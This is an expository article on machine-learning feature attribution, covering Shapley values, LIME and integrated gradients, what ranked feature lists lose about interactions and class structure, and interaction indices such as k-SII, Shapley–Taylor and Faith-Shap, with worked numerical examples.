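# Representing feature interactions and class structure in model explanations

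## How a model's behaviour becomes a ranked list of features

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each part of the input a number for how far it moved the output up or down. A part might be an applicant's age, the word "refund", or a patch of sky in a photograph. Software usually sorts these numbers, keeps the largest and draws them as a short bar chart. Most people see model explanations as a ranked list of this kind.

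A ranked list gives each feature its own line, even though two features can matter only in combination. A list for a single class also doesn't show when another class relies on mostly the same features and differs in one. Researchers have proposed richer formats that keep this information, including interaction scores, contrasts between classes, graphs, rules and concept lattices. To see what these formats add, we first need to understand how a model's behaviour is ordinarily turned into a list.

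### Outputs and features

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For each class $c$ it computes a raw score, the logit $f_c$, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits.

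A feature is whatever unit of the input the explanation scores, such as a column of a table, a word, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels (a "super-pixel"), or a visual concept that another method has extracted. The model may compute with different units. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the method LIME, deliberately separates the two. A text classifier may use embeddings, which are long vectors of numbers that represent words, while the explanation scores only whether each word is present. This choice limits what the explanation can show. In the paper's example, scoring patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole image.

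### From the model to a value function

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 explanation methods and found that all of them work by simulating the removal of features. Specifying such a method means choosing which model behaviour to explain, how to remove features, and how to summarise the results.

For a classifier, the behaviour is usually the output for one class, as a logit or as a probability. The choice can change how large a feature's effect appears. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the leading logit. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the leading probability rises from 0.67 to 0.84. With logits of 8, 1 and 0, the feature has the same effect on the logit but changes the probability by less than 0.001. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the trade-off for LIME, which fits a linear formula to the model's output. A linear formula can produce any real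 number, so it suits logits better than probabilities, but its coefficients then describe changes in a quantity less directly related to the model's decision.

Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so methods that remove a feature usually have to replace it with something. Some use zeros, a grey patch or a blur. Others draw replacement values from the data and average the resulting outputs. When features are correlated, the result depends on whether the replacement values take account of the remaining features. A few methods instead train a separate model for every subset of features.

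Together, these two choices define the value function $v(S)$, which gives the model's output when only the features in a subset $S$ of the full feature set $N$ are kept. So $v(N)$ is the model's actual output for the input, and $v(\varnothing)$ is its output with every feature removed. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets, so twenty features give more than a million values. Covert and colleagues point out that nobody can take in such a function whole. The last choice is therefore a rule for condensing $v$. Most attribution methods condense it to one score per feature, and many of them choose scores that add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

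### The Shapley value

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives a small example of how to divide a model's output among its features. A model computes a sickness score from two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with either alone, and 2 with both. For a patient with both, there are 2 points to divide between fever and cough.

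The obvious approaches give very different results. Removing fever from the full set raises the score from 2 to 5, so fever gets a credit of −3, and so does cough. Adding fever to the empty set instead gives it a credit of 5, and the same is true of cough. Neither pair of credits adds up to the full set's score of 2.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing the joint winnings of players in a game, averages over the orders in which features can arrive. If fever arrives first, it contributes 5. If it arrives second, it contributes 2 − 5 = −3. The average is 1. Cough gets 1 by the same reasoning, and the two scores add up to 2 as they should. For $d$ features the formula is

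$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to the subset $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

The case for this rule over others rests on axioms. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, give the classical set:

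- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same contribution to every subset get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms for every value function. The proof breaks $v$ into pieces called dividends, each belonging to one set of features, and the axioms require each dividend to be split equally among the features in its set.

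Others had applied Shapley values to models before 2017, but Lundberg and Lee gave the approach its name, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), and much of its reputation. In SHAP, $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the features in $S$, so the scores sum to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods explain a prediction as a sum of per-feature scores. They proved that, within this family, only Shapley values add up to the model's output, assign zero to missing features, and never decrease for a feature when the model changes so that that feature contributes more to every subset.

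Computing the scores exactly requires all $2^d$ values, which Sarpong and Commey judge generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. Kernel SHAP instead estimates the scores from a sample of subsets. For models built from decision trees, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that computes the exact scores in polynomial time.

### LIME and integrated gradients

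LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) scores features by fitting a linear formula around one input. It switches off random subsets of the words or patches, runs the model on each altered copy, and gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. The formula may use at most $K$ features, and its coefficients are the scores. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, it recovered more than 90% of those features. They also acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear formula to find. LIME's heuristic weighting does not generally produce Shapley values, but Lundberg and Lee found a weighting of the subsets under which the same kind of regression returns them exactly.

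Neural networks offer a cheaper source of scores, the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as one input value changes slightly. On its own it can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ would get no credit for an output that it plainly raised from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and adds up the gradients along the way:

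$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and in practice 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough.

The two approaches can disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller feature all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right. The choice of baseline also affects the attributions. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey compute integrated gradients of one half each from the baseline (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from the baseline (1, 0). Both results are valid, since each explains the change from a different baseline.

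### From scores to a list

All the scores so far belong to one input and one class. For a classifier with many classes, the usual display begins by selecting one of them, typically the predicted one. Ribeiro and colleagues deal with the matter in a footnote: with multiple classes, LIME explains each separately. To explain a single prediction, software then sorts the features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. To describe the model as a whole, it averages the absolute scores over $n$ inputs:

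$$I_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_i(x^{(j)})\bigr|$$

SHAP's *bar plot* shows this average when it receives the scores for a whole dataset, with at most ten bars by default. Without absolute values, a feature that pushes half the predictions up and half of them down would average out to nothing. However, absolute values also remove the direction of the effect.

It helps to count. Take a classifier with 10 classes and 20 features, and apply it to 1,000 inputs.

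| Stage | Numbers left | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Value function for every class and input | about 10 billion | |
| One class selected | about 1 billion | relations between classes |
| One score per feature and input | 20,000 | combinations of features |
| Absolute scores averaged over inputs | 20 | differences between instances; direction |
| Top ten kept | 10 | the lower half of the ranking |

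The procedure is meant to reduce the ten billion numbers to far fewer, and most of them are surely uninformative. But it discards them by type, without checking whether they mattered for the model in question.

Explaining one class at a time loses the relations between classes. Ribeiro and colleagues use LIME to explain why an image classifier labelled a photograph electric guitar (probability 0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The guitar was acoustic. LIME produces a separate set of patches for each label, and the fretboard stands out for "electric guitar". The reader has to compare the pictures to work out whether the fretboard also counts towards "acoustic guitar", and so whether it led the classifier to favour electric over acoustic.

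Reducing $v$ to one score per feature loses information about how features combine. In the sickness example, fever and cough each score 1. They would get the same scores in a model where every symptom adds one point, even though a second symptom raises the sickness score in that model and lowers it in the original. Lundberg and colleagues, who helped popularize SHAP, say that a single number per feature merges the feature's own effect with its interactions.

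Averaging removes the differences between instances. A feature that shifts one prediction in a hundred by 10 gets the same average as a feature that shifts every prediction by 0.1. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model of mortality risk on 14,407 people and 79 features, and found medical measurements that ranked low overall but mattered enormously for a few individuals. They also found that a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones. Their "beeswarm" plot improves on the average by drawing a dot for each person, which keeps the spread and direction of the effects. But SHAP's version still orders features by mean absolute score and shows ten by default, so a feature with rare but large effects can be left out.

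### Why the list became the default

Convenience partly explains the use of ranked feature lists. LIME and Kernel SHAP only need to run the model, so they work on nearly any model, and major packages for tree models added fast SHAP code. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers use a global analysis to pick out the dominant variables, then local attributions to examine a critical failure or a promising design.

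The uniqueness theorem also gave the scores authority, perhaps more than it justifies. It determines a unique division only for a given $v$, and $v$ depends on which output is chosen and how features are removed. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so the order of the list depends heavily on the method.

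Shapley values also appear to divide credit as people would. Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 people to split a sickness score among three symptoms in twelve scenarios, and methods based on Shapley values matched the consensus in all twelve. However, the models were tiny, and the task required one number per symptom. The study therefore supports Shapley values as a way to fill in such a list, but it could not show that people would have chosen a list.

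Readability is another reason to use a short list. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that lay readers may be more comfortable with a small number of weighted features than with the structured models an expert can read, and in their experiments such lists helped lay readers improve a classifier. The original classifier told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but its accuracy was 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. LIME's lists for it featured words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and are unrelated to religion. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning removed words that looked irrelevant, and after three rounds of about four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

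In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students saw the same pictures both times, so a second look may explain some of the change, but hardly all of it. The snow and the header words were easy to catch because a person could recognise each fault from a single feature, without knowing what that feature combined with or how it affected any other class.

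## What a ranked list loses about features that act together

The Shapley value loses information about feature combinations at one step, when it divides the joint effect of several features among them.

### Dividends and their equal split

The dividend of a set of features is the part of the value function that belongs to that whole set and to none of its subsets. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) describes it as what a set adds "on top of everything smaller than it". For two features, that means taking their joint output and subtracting what each contributes alone:

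$$m(\{1,2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

For a set $S$ of any size, the formula alternates signs over all its subsets:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

In the sickness example, fever and cough each have a dividend of 5, the score that either symptom produces alone. The pair has a dividend of −8, because the two symptoms together score 2, not the 10 that their separate effects would add up to. No information has been lost so far, because adding $v(\varnothing)$ and the dividends of all the subsets of $S$ gives back $v(S)$.

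The Shapley value then divides each dividend equally among the members of its set:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

The equal shares come from averaging over orders of arrival. A set's dividend enters the output only when its last member arrives, and that member gets all of it. Each member arrives last equally often, so on average they get the same amount. Fever gets its own 5 plus half of −8, for a total of 1. The split does not depend on the form of the joint effect. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that a term such as $x_1^2 x_2 x_3^2$ is divided equally among its three features, although their exponents differ.

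With $n$ features there are $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets, and their dividends can vary independently, so the games on $n$ players form a space of $2^n - 1$ dimensions (*The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, 2026). For ten features, the Shapley value reduces 1,023 dividends to 10 scores, and the value function can still vary in 1,013 dimensions without changing those scores. Many of the dividends may be close to zero in a real model, but we can't tell from the scores whether they are. This is why *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) turns to interaction indices, which score pairs and larger groups separately.

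### Different models, same scores

Two features are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, the input is (1, 1), and removing a feature means setting it to 0. The table compares three simple models and the sickness score, where fever is feature 1.

| Model | Output with one feature | Output with both | Dividends: 1, 2, pair | Attributions | Drop when feature 1 is removed |
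|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| $2 \cdot (x_1$ AND $x_2)$ | 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| $2 \cdot (x_1$ OR $x_2)$ | 2 | 2 | 2, 2, −2 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Sickness score | 5 | 2 | 5, 5, −8 | 1, 1 | −3 |

All four give the same list, but removing feature 1 halves the output of the sum, reduces the output of the AND to zero, leaves the OR unchanged and raises the sickness score from 2 to 5. In general, if the pair has dividend $d$ and both attributions are 1, the drop in output is $1 + d/2$, which can be any number.

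The difference matters to anyone acting on the explanation. Suppose the output is a risk score and the features are two problems in a loan application. Fixing one problem might remove half the risk, all of it or none, and the applicant cannot tell which from the attributions. A taxonomy in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) gives such cases different labels, such as "amplified" for the AND pattern and "redundant" for the OR pattern.

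Cutting the list to its top few entries makes redundancy more harmful. For example, the model $3 \cdot (x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + 1.2\,x_3$ outputs 4.2 when all three features equal 1, and the Shapley values are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.2. The top two entries are $x_1$ and $x_2$, which together produce only 3. Keeping $x_1$ and $x_3$ would have preserved the full 4.2.

*MinShap* (2026) makes the corresponding point about choosing features for prediction. In its example, $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, which influences the outcome. Once we know $X_3$, the other two add nothing. But if each step adds independent noise of variance 1, and we credit features with the variance they explain, the Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. $X_1$ gets a positive score because it is informative in the orders where it is added first.

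### Averaging hides more

Averaging scores over many inputs can conceal an interaction even when the model computes nothing else. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, where each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. Knowing one feature leaves the expected output at 0, so neither feature has a dividend of its own. The pair's dividend is the whole output, split equally between the two features. Both score ½ when their signs agree and −½ when they differ, so each feature's average score is 0.

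The signed mean over the four possible inputs is zero for both features, although the model depends only on them. Averaging absolute values shows the size of the effect, which is ½ for each feature. But the additive model $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ also gives each feature ½ or −½ on every input, so its bar chart is identical.

A beeswarm plot, which shows one dot per input, does distinguish these two models. In the additive model, every dot with $x_1 = 1$ lies at ½. In the product model, half of those dots lie at ½ and half at −½. A careful reader could conclude that something else changes the effect of $x_1$, but the plot doesn't identify $x_2$ as the cause.

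### How attribution methods handle AND, OR and XOR

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested 14 attribution methods on problems where the relevant inputs are known. They built 21 small datasets from logical formulas using AND, OR and XOR (true if exactly one input is true), and added inputs that don't affect the answer. They then trained convolutional networks and Transformers on these datasets. About three quarters of the original networks reached 100% accuracy, and the main results use only those.

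A method fails the test on an example if an input needed for the answer scores below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. When any one of several inputs would settle the answer, only one of them has to score high enough. This seems undemanding, but with both classes weighted equally, integrated gradients failed on 26% of examples, Kernel SHAP on 45% and the worst method on 53%. All the methods had trouble with XOR. Many also did worse when the answer depended on every input, as with a true AND, than when a single input sufficed, as with a true OR. Grad-CAM, which scores inputs from a network's internal activations, showed the opposite pattern.

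Dividends explain part of the difficulty with XOR. At the input (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), XOR outputs 0, while either feature alone gives 1. The dividends are 1 for each feature and −2 for the pair, so both Shapley values are 0. Both features look irrelevant even though removing either would flip the output, and better estimation cannot fix this because the values are already exact.

The failures on AND need another explanation, because exact Shapley values place both features of a true AND above an irrelevant one. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect the cause is the networks' real-valued outputs, which irrelevant inputs can shift slightly even when every classification is correct. So the failure rates reflect both the limits of giving each feature one score and the peculiarities of particular methods and networks.

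Schwenke and Atzmueller also tested scores for pairs of inputs. For each class, they averaged the scores that particular input values received, used the averages as weights in a simple classifier, and checked how often it agreed with the network. Agreement was higher with weights for pairs than with weights for single inputs for all 14 methods, rising from 51% to 67% for Kernel SHAP and from 60% to 76% for attention scores.

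This is limited evidence for interaction scores because ten of the methods don't produce pair scores. The researchers copied those methods' single scores into a table of pairs, so their gain comes from recording which values occur together, without measuring any interaction. SHAP-IQ, which does estimate interactions, reached only 61%. Pair scores can also be insufficient, since an XOR of $n$ inputs can require a score for all $n$ together.

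Schwenke and Atzmueller think XOR is rare in practice. They argue that recognising an object in a photograph mostly means finding one of many acceptable combinations (OR) of parts (AND). That is plausible for photographs, but they did not test it. Even if XOR is rare, AND and OR are enough to make identical lists misleading, as the table shows.

### When a list is enough

The Shapley value is still reasonable when the question is how to divide a total. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), for example, uses Shapley values to divide a change in a measured quantity among its causes. Any such division has to assign the joint effects to individual causes. The Shapley value divides them equally, and *The Weighted Möbius Score* (2023) treats this as a reason to call it fair even without its axioms.

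There is also a case where the list loses no interactions. If every dividend of order two or more is zero, then

$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

Ten scores and $v(\varnothing)$ now reproduce all 1,024 values exactly. Drawing an interaction graph for such a model would be pointless.

Fair division does not by itself determine each feature's score. Suppose two features produce 3 and 1 alone and 8 together, so that the pair's dividend is 4. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving the features 5 and 3. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) also describes the proportional Shapley value, which divides the 4 in proportion to what each feature produces alone, giving them 6 and 2. Both rules distribute the full 8.

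A more serious problem is that the reader cannot tell from the list whether the additive case applies. To find out, someone has to compare the scores with the model's outputs when features are removed. For the AND model, the scores imply an output of 1 when only one feature is present, but the actual output is 0. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) points to Shapley residuals as a general measure of such departures from additivity.

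The value function must also be additive, which is a stronger condition than the model's formula being additive. Suppose two classes start with equal logits and two features each add 2 to the logit of the first class. The probability of that class rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with one feature and to 0.98 with both. The effects are additive in the logits, but on the probability scale the pair has a dividend of −0.28.

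Correlation can have the same effect, so *Shapley Sets* (2023) distinguishes interaction in the model from interaction in the data. Suppose the model is again $x_1 + x_2$, but the features are exact copies with an average of zero. If the replacement values take account of the remaining feature, either feature reveals the other, and the output at (1, 1) is 2 whether one feature is known or both. The sum then has the same value function as the OR model. The two kinds of interaction can also mask each other. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) reports a case where the Shapley residual was non-zero when the features were independent but zero at a non-zero correlation.

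Copied features also affect the order of the list. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, then the additive models $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ make identical predictions. With a fixed baseline of zero, their attributions at (1, 1) are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), so the top feature depends on which formula training produced.

### Why the order can change after retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this problem into a theorem about collinear features, meaning features that correlate strongly with one another. It concerns rankings of a feature's overall importance, such as its mean absolute SHAP value, and three properties we might want them to have:

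- Faithful: the ranking puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ a higher score.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if different models rank some pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose model A gives income a higher score than debt, and model B gives debt the higher score. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. Stability then requires income to come first for model B as well, which contradicts faithfulness to model B.

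The proof takes four lines, so the main question is whether such models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue from symmetry that they do. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them inside a model gives another model with the same expected error and the two features' scores exchanged. A randomised training procedure with no built-in preference between the features is equally likely to produce either model.

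Stability is a strong requirement, because two models that rely on different features should have different explanations. The theorem therefore doesn't count against a list that describes one fixed model. It matters when people treat the list as a fact about the data, or compare explanations before and after retraining.

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Two of these, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", had a correlation of 0.98, and their order in the importance ranking flipped 48% of the time. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 flipped only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important. On a set of real loans, no correlated pair had an unstable order. In practice, then, correlated features must also have similar importance for their order to be unstable.

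In a survey of 77 public datasets, 52 (68%) had at least one pair of correlated features that were ranked in their less common order in more than 10% of 20 training runs. The pair could be anywhere in the list, so the top feature may not have changed in all 52. But the top feature can change too. In a simulation with five correlated income features and 25 models, 43% of 6,602 rejected loan applicants got a different main reason depending on the model.

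Some of the instability in such experiments has other causes. The 50 breast cancer models had different test sets, and when Caraker and colleagues fixed the test set, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. Sampling inside the explanation method can also contribute. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained one rejected loan application twice with the same trained model, and the two top-three lists had no feature in common. They found that retraining generally caused more disagreement on small datasets, and resampling the replacement values caused more on large ones. The breast cancer results fit this pattern. The dataset has only 569 cases, and rerunning Kernel SHAP on one neural network made 11% of pairs unstable, compared with 87% across retrained networks.

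Caraker and colleagues propose training several models, averaging their scores, and leaving features tied when the average cannot reliably separate them. This produces a partial order, in which some pairs are unranked. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the flip rate within correlated groups from 19% to 4%.

The flip rate for perimeter and area fell more slowly. It was still 30% with 25 models and reached zero with 50, probably because there were only 50 models to draw from. By the researchers' formula, bringing the rate down to 5% would take about 120 models. Reporting a tie makes more sense in such cases. The average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so someone debugging a deployed model still needs that model's own scores.

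Reporting ties avoids ranking equal features arbitrarily, but it does not recover the dividends. The two features have equal scores in both the AND model and the OR model, so they would appear as a tie in each. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender could describe income and debt-to-income ratio as "jointly the primary risk factors", but a rejected applicant would still not know whether improving one of them is enough.

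## Scores for interactions between features

A ranked list of features can't show joint effects, so the obvious remedy is to score combinations too, for example by giving a score to each feature and another to each pair. There is one sensible way to do this with two features, but researchers have proposed several ways for more than two, and a score can be positive under one method and negative under another.

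### The second-order difference

For two features $i$ and $j$ on their own, the interaction is the pair's dividend, which is −8 in the sickness example. It is how much one feature's effect changes when the other is added, and it is the same whichever feature we start with. Fever changes the score by 5 when cough is absent and by −3 when cough is present, and −3 − 5 = −8.

If the model has other features, we can take the same difference in the presence of any set $T$ of them:

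$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, call this a discrete derivative. For three features, we subtract the pair's difference without the third feature from the pair's difference with it. Continuing in this way gives a formula for any set $S$ that doesn't overlap with $T$:

$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L)$$

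When $T$ is empty, this is the dividend of $S$. Otherwise its value depends on $T$, and that causes the trouble.

Suppose a bank's model computes the AND of four features, outputting 1 if an applicant passes all four checks and 0 otherwise. Removing a feature means failing that check. For the interaction between the first two checks, the difference is 0 if the applicant fails either of the other two, because the output is then 0 regardless of the first two. If the applicant passes both of the others, the difference is 1. The pair therefore has four differences, 0, 0, 0 and 1, one for each possible $T$.

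With 20 features there are 190 pairs, and each pair has $2^{18}$ = 262,144 differences. An interaction index averages these into one score per pair. The user also has to choose a maximum order, because scoring every possible set would produce as many scores as there are dividends. Up to order 2, the bank's model has ten scores, four for single checks and six for pairs. But its only non-zero dividend belongs to the set of all four checks, which has no score of its own. Each index distributes this dividend differently over the ten scores.

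### The Shapley interaction index

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, trace the oldest index to work by Owen in 1972, which covered pairs. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, gave axioms for sets of any size. With $d$ features in all, the Shapley interaction index of $S$ is

$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-|S|)!}{(d-|S|+1)!}\, \Delta_S v(T)$$

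We can read the fractions as probabilities. If we treat the members of $S$ as one item and add it and the remaining features in a random order, the score is the expected difference when we add that item. In the bank's model, a pair and the two other checks make three items. The difference is 1 only if we add the pair last, which happens a third of the time, so every pair scores 1/3.

Like the Shapley value, the index satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. A recursive axiom makes it unique by relating the score of each larger set to the scores of smaller ones. For a pair, the score must equal the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always present, minus the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always absent. If every applicant passes check 2, check 1 shares the output equally with two others, so its Shapley value is 1/3. If every applicant fails check 2, the Shapley value of check 1 is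 0. The pair's score is the difference, 1/3, as before.

The index does not satisfy efficiency. Its scores for single features are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the model's output of 1. The six pairs add another 2, so the total is 3.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, repaired this for pairs. Their SHAP interaction values form a matrix with a row and a column for each feature. Each pair's index is split between two cells, and whatever remains of a feature's Shapley value $\phi_i$ becomes its main effect, on the diagonal:

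$$\Phi_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2} I_{ij}, \qquad \Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}$$

Each row now adds up to the feature's Shapley value, and the whole matrix adds up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. For the sickness score, the diagonal cells hold 5 each and the other two cells hold −4 each. Each off-diagonal cell holds half of the pair's interaction, so a reader has to double it to get the full −8.

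For tree models, Lundberg and colleagues compute the matrix quickly by running their algorithm for Shapley values twice per feature, once with that feature fixed as present and once with it fixed as absent. In their later paper on trees, they wrote that, as far as they knew, this was the first method to show interactions in a single prediction other than by listing the paths through the trees.

### k-SII

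Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended the same repair to any maximum order $k$. They called the results n-Shapley values, and later work often calls them k-SII. Sets of size $k$ keep their Shapley interaction index, and smaller sets get a correction:

$$\Phi^k_S = \sum_{K \subseteq N \setminus S,\; |K| \le k-|S|} B_{|K|}\, I_{S \cup K}$$

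The coefficients are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30. They are the numbers that make the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The formula gives the Shapley values at $k = 1$, the SHAP interaction values with the two halves of each pair's score added together at $k = 2$, and the dividends at $k = d$.

A set's k-SII score can change a lot as the maximum order increases. In the bank's model, each pair of checks scores 1/3 at order 2. At order 3, each set of three checks scores 1/2, and each pair's score drops to −1/6 to compensate. At order 4, the set of all four checks scores 1 and every other set scores 0. A pair's k-SII score therefore means little unless we know the maximum order.

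### Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap

Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted scores that add up without corrections of this kind. They kept linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency, and replaced the recursive axiom with one they call interaction distribution. If a model's output depends on a pure interaction, such as an AND of several features, then its subsets below the maximum order must get zero. The result is the Shapley–Taylor index, which has a simple form in terms of the dividends $m(T)$:

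$$I^{\mathrm{ST}}_S = \begin{cases} m(S) & \text{if } |S| < k \\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{T \supseteq S} m(T) \Big/ \binom{|T|}{k} & \text{if } |S| = k \end{cases}$$

Each set with fewer than $k$ features gets only its own dividend. The dividend of each set with more than $k$ features is split equally among its subsets of size $k$. The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point and puts everything else into a remainder. Here that point is the empty set, and the scores at order $k$ are the remainder.

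Tsai and colleagues started instead from the weighted regression behind Kernel SHAP, which finds the single-feature scores whose sums come closest to $v(S)$ over all subsets. Faith-Shap adds scores for larger sets to the same regression. It chooses scores $E_T$ to minimise

$$\sum_{S} \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} \Bigl( v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \le k} E_T \Bigr)^2$$

while matching $v(\varnothing)$ and $v(N)$ exactly. Tsai and colleagues proved that among indices that come from a regression of this type, Faith-Shap is the only one that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency.

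| Index | Efficient? | What makes it unique | Interactions above the maximum order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | No | Recursive axiom | Count towards every smaller set, so the total is too large or too small |
| k-SII | Yes | Top order taken from the Shapley interaction index | Spread over all orders, with corrections of either sign |
| Shapley–Taylor | Yes | Interaction distribution axiom | Go only to sets of the top order, in equal shares |
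| Faith-Shap | Yes | Best weighted fit to $v$ | Spread over all orders as the fit requires |

All four satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom.

### The four-feature AND, worked in full

We can now explain the bank's model up to order 2 with each efficient index. The table shows the scores and the output they predict for an applicant who passes only some of the checks. This prediction is the sum of the scores for each check passed and each pair of those checks.

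| Explanation | Each check | Each pair | Implied output, 1 check | 2 checks | 3 checks | 4 checks | Squared error over all 16 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values only | 1/4 | none | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 2-SII | −1/4 | 1/3 | −1/4 | −1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | −1/5 | −1/10 | 3/10 | 1 | 0.58 |
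| The model itself | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The scores in each explanation add up to 1, as efficiency requires. In 2-SII, for example, the four checks score −1/4 each and the six pairs score 1/3 each, which gives −1 + 2 = 1. Adding pairs greatly improves the fit under every index, but no set of ten scores of this kind can reproduce the model.

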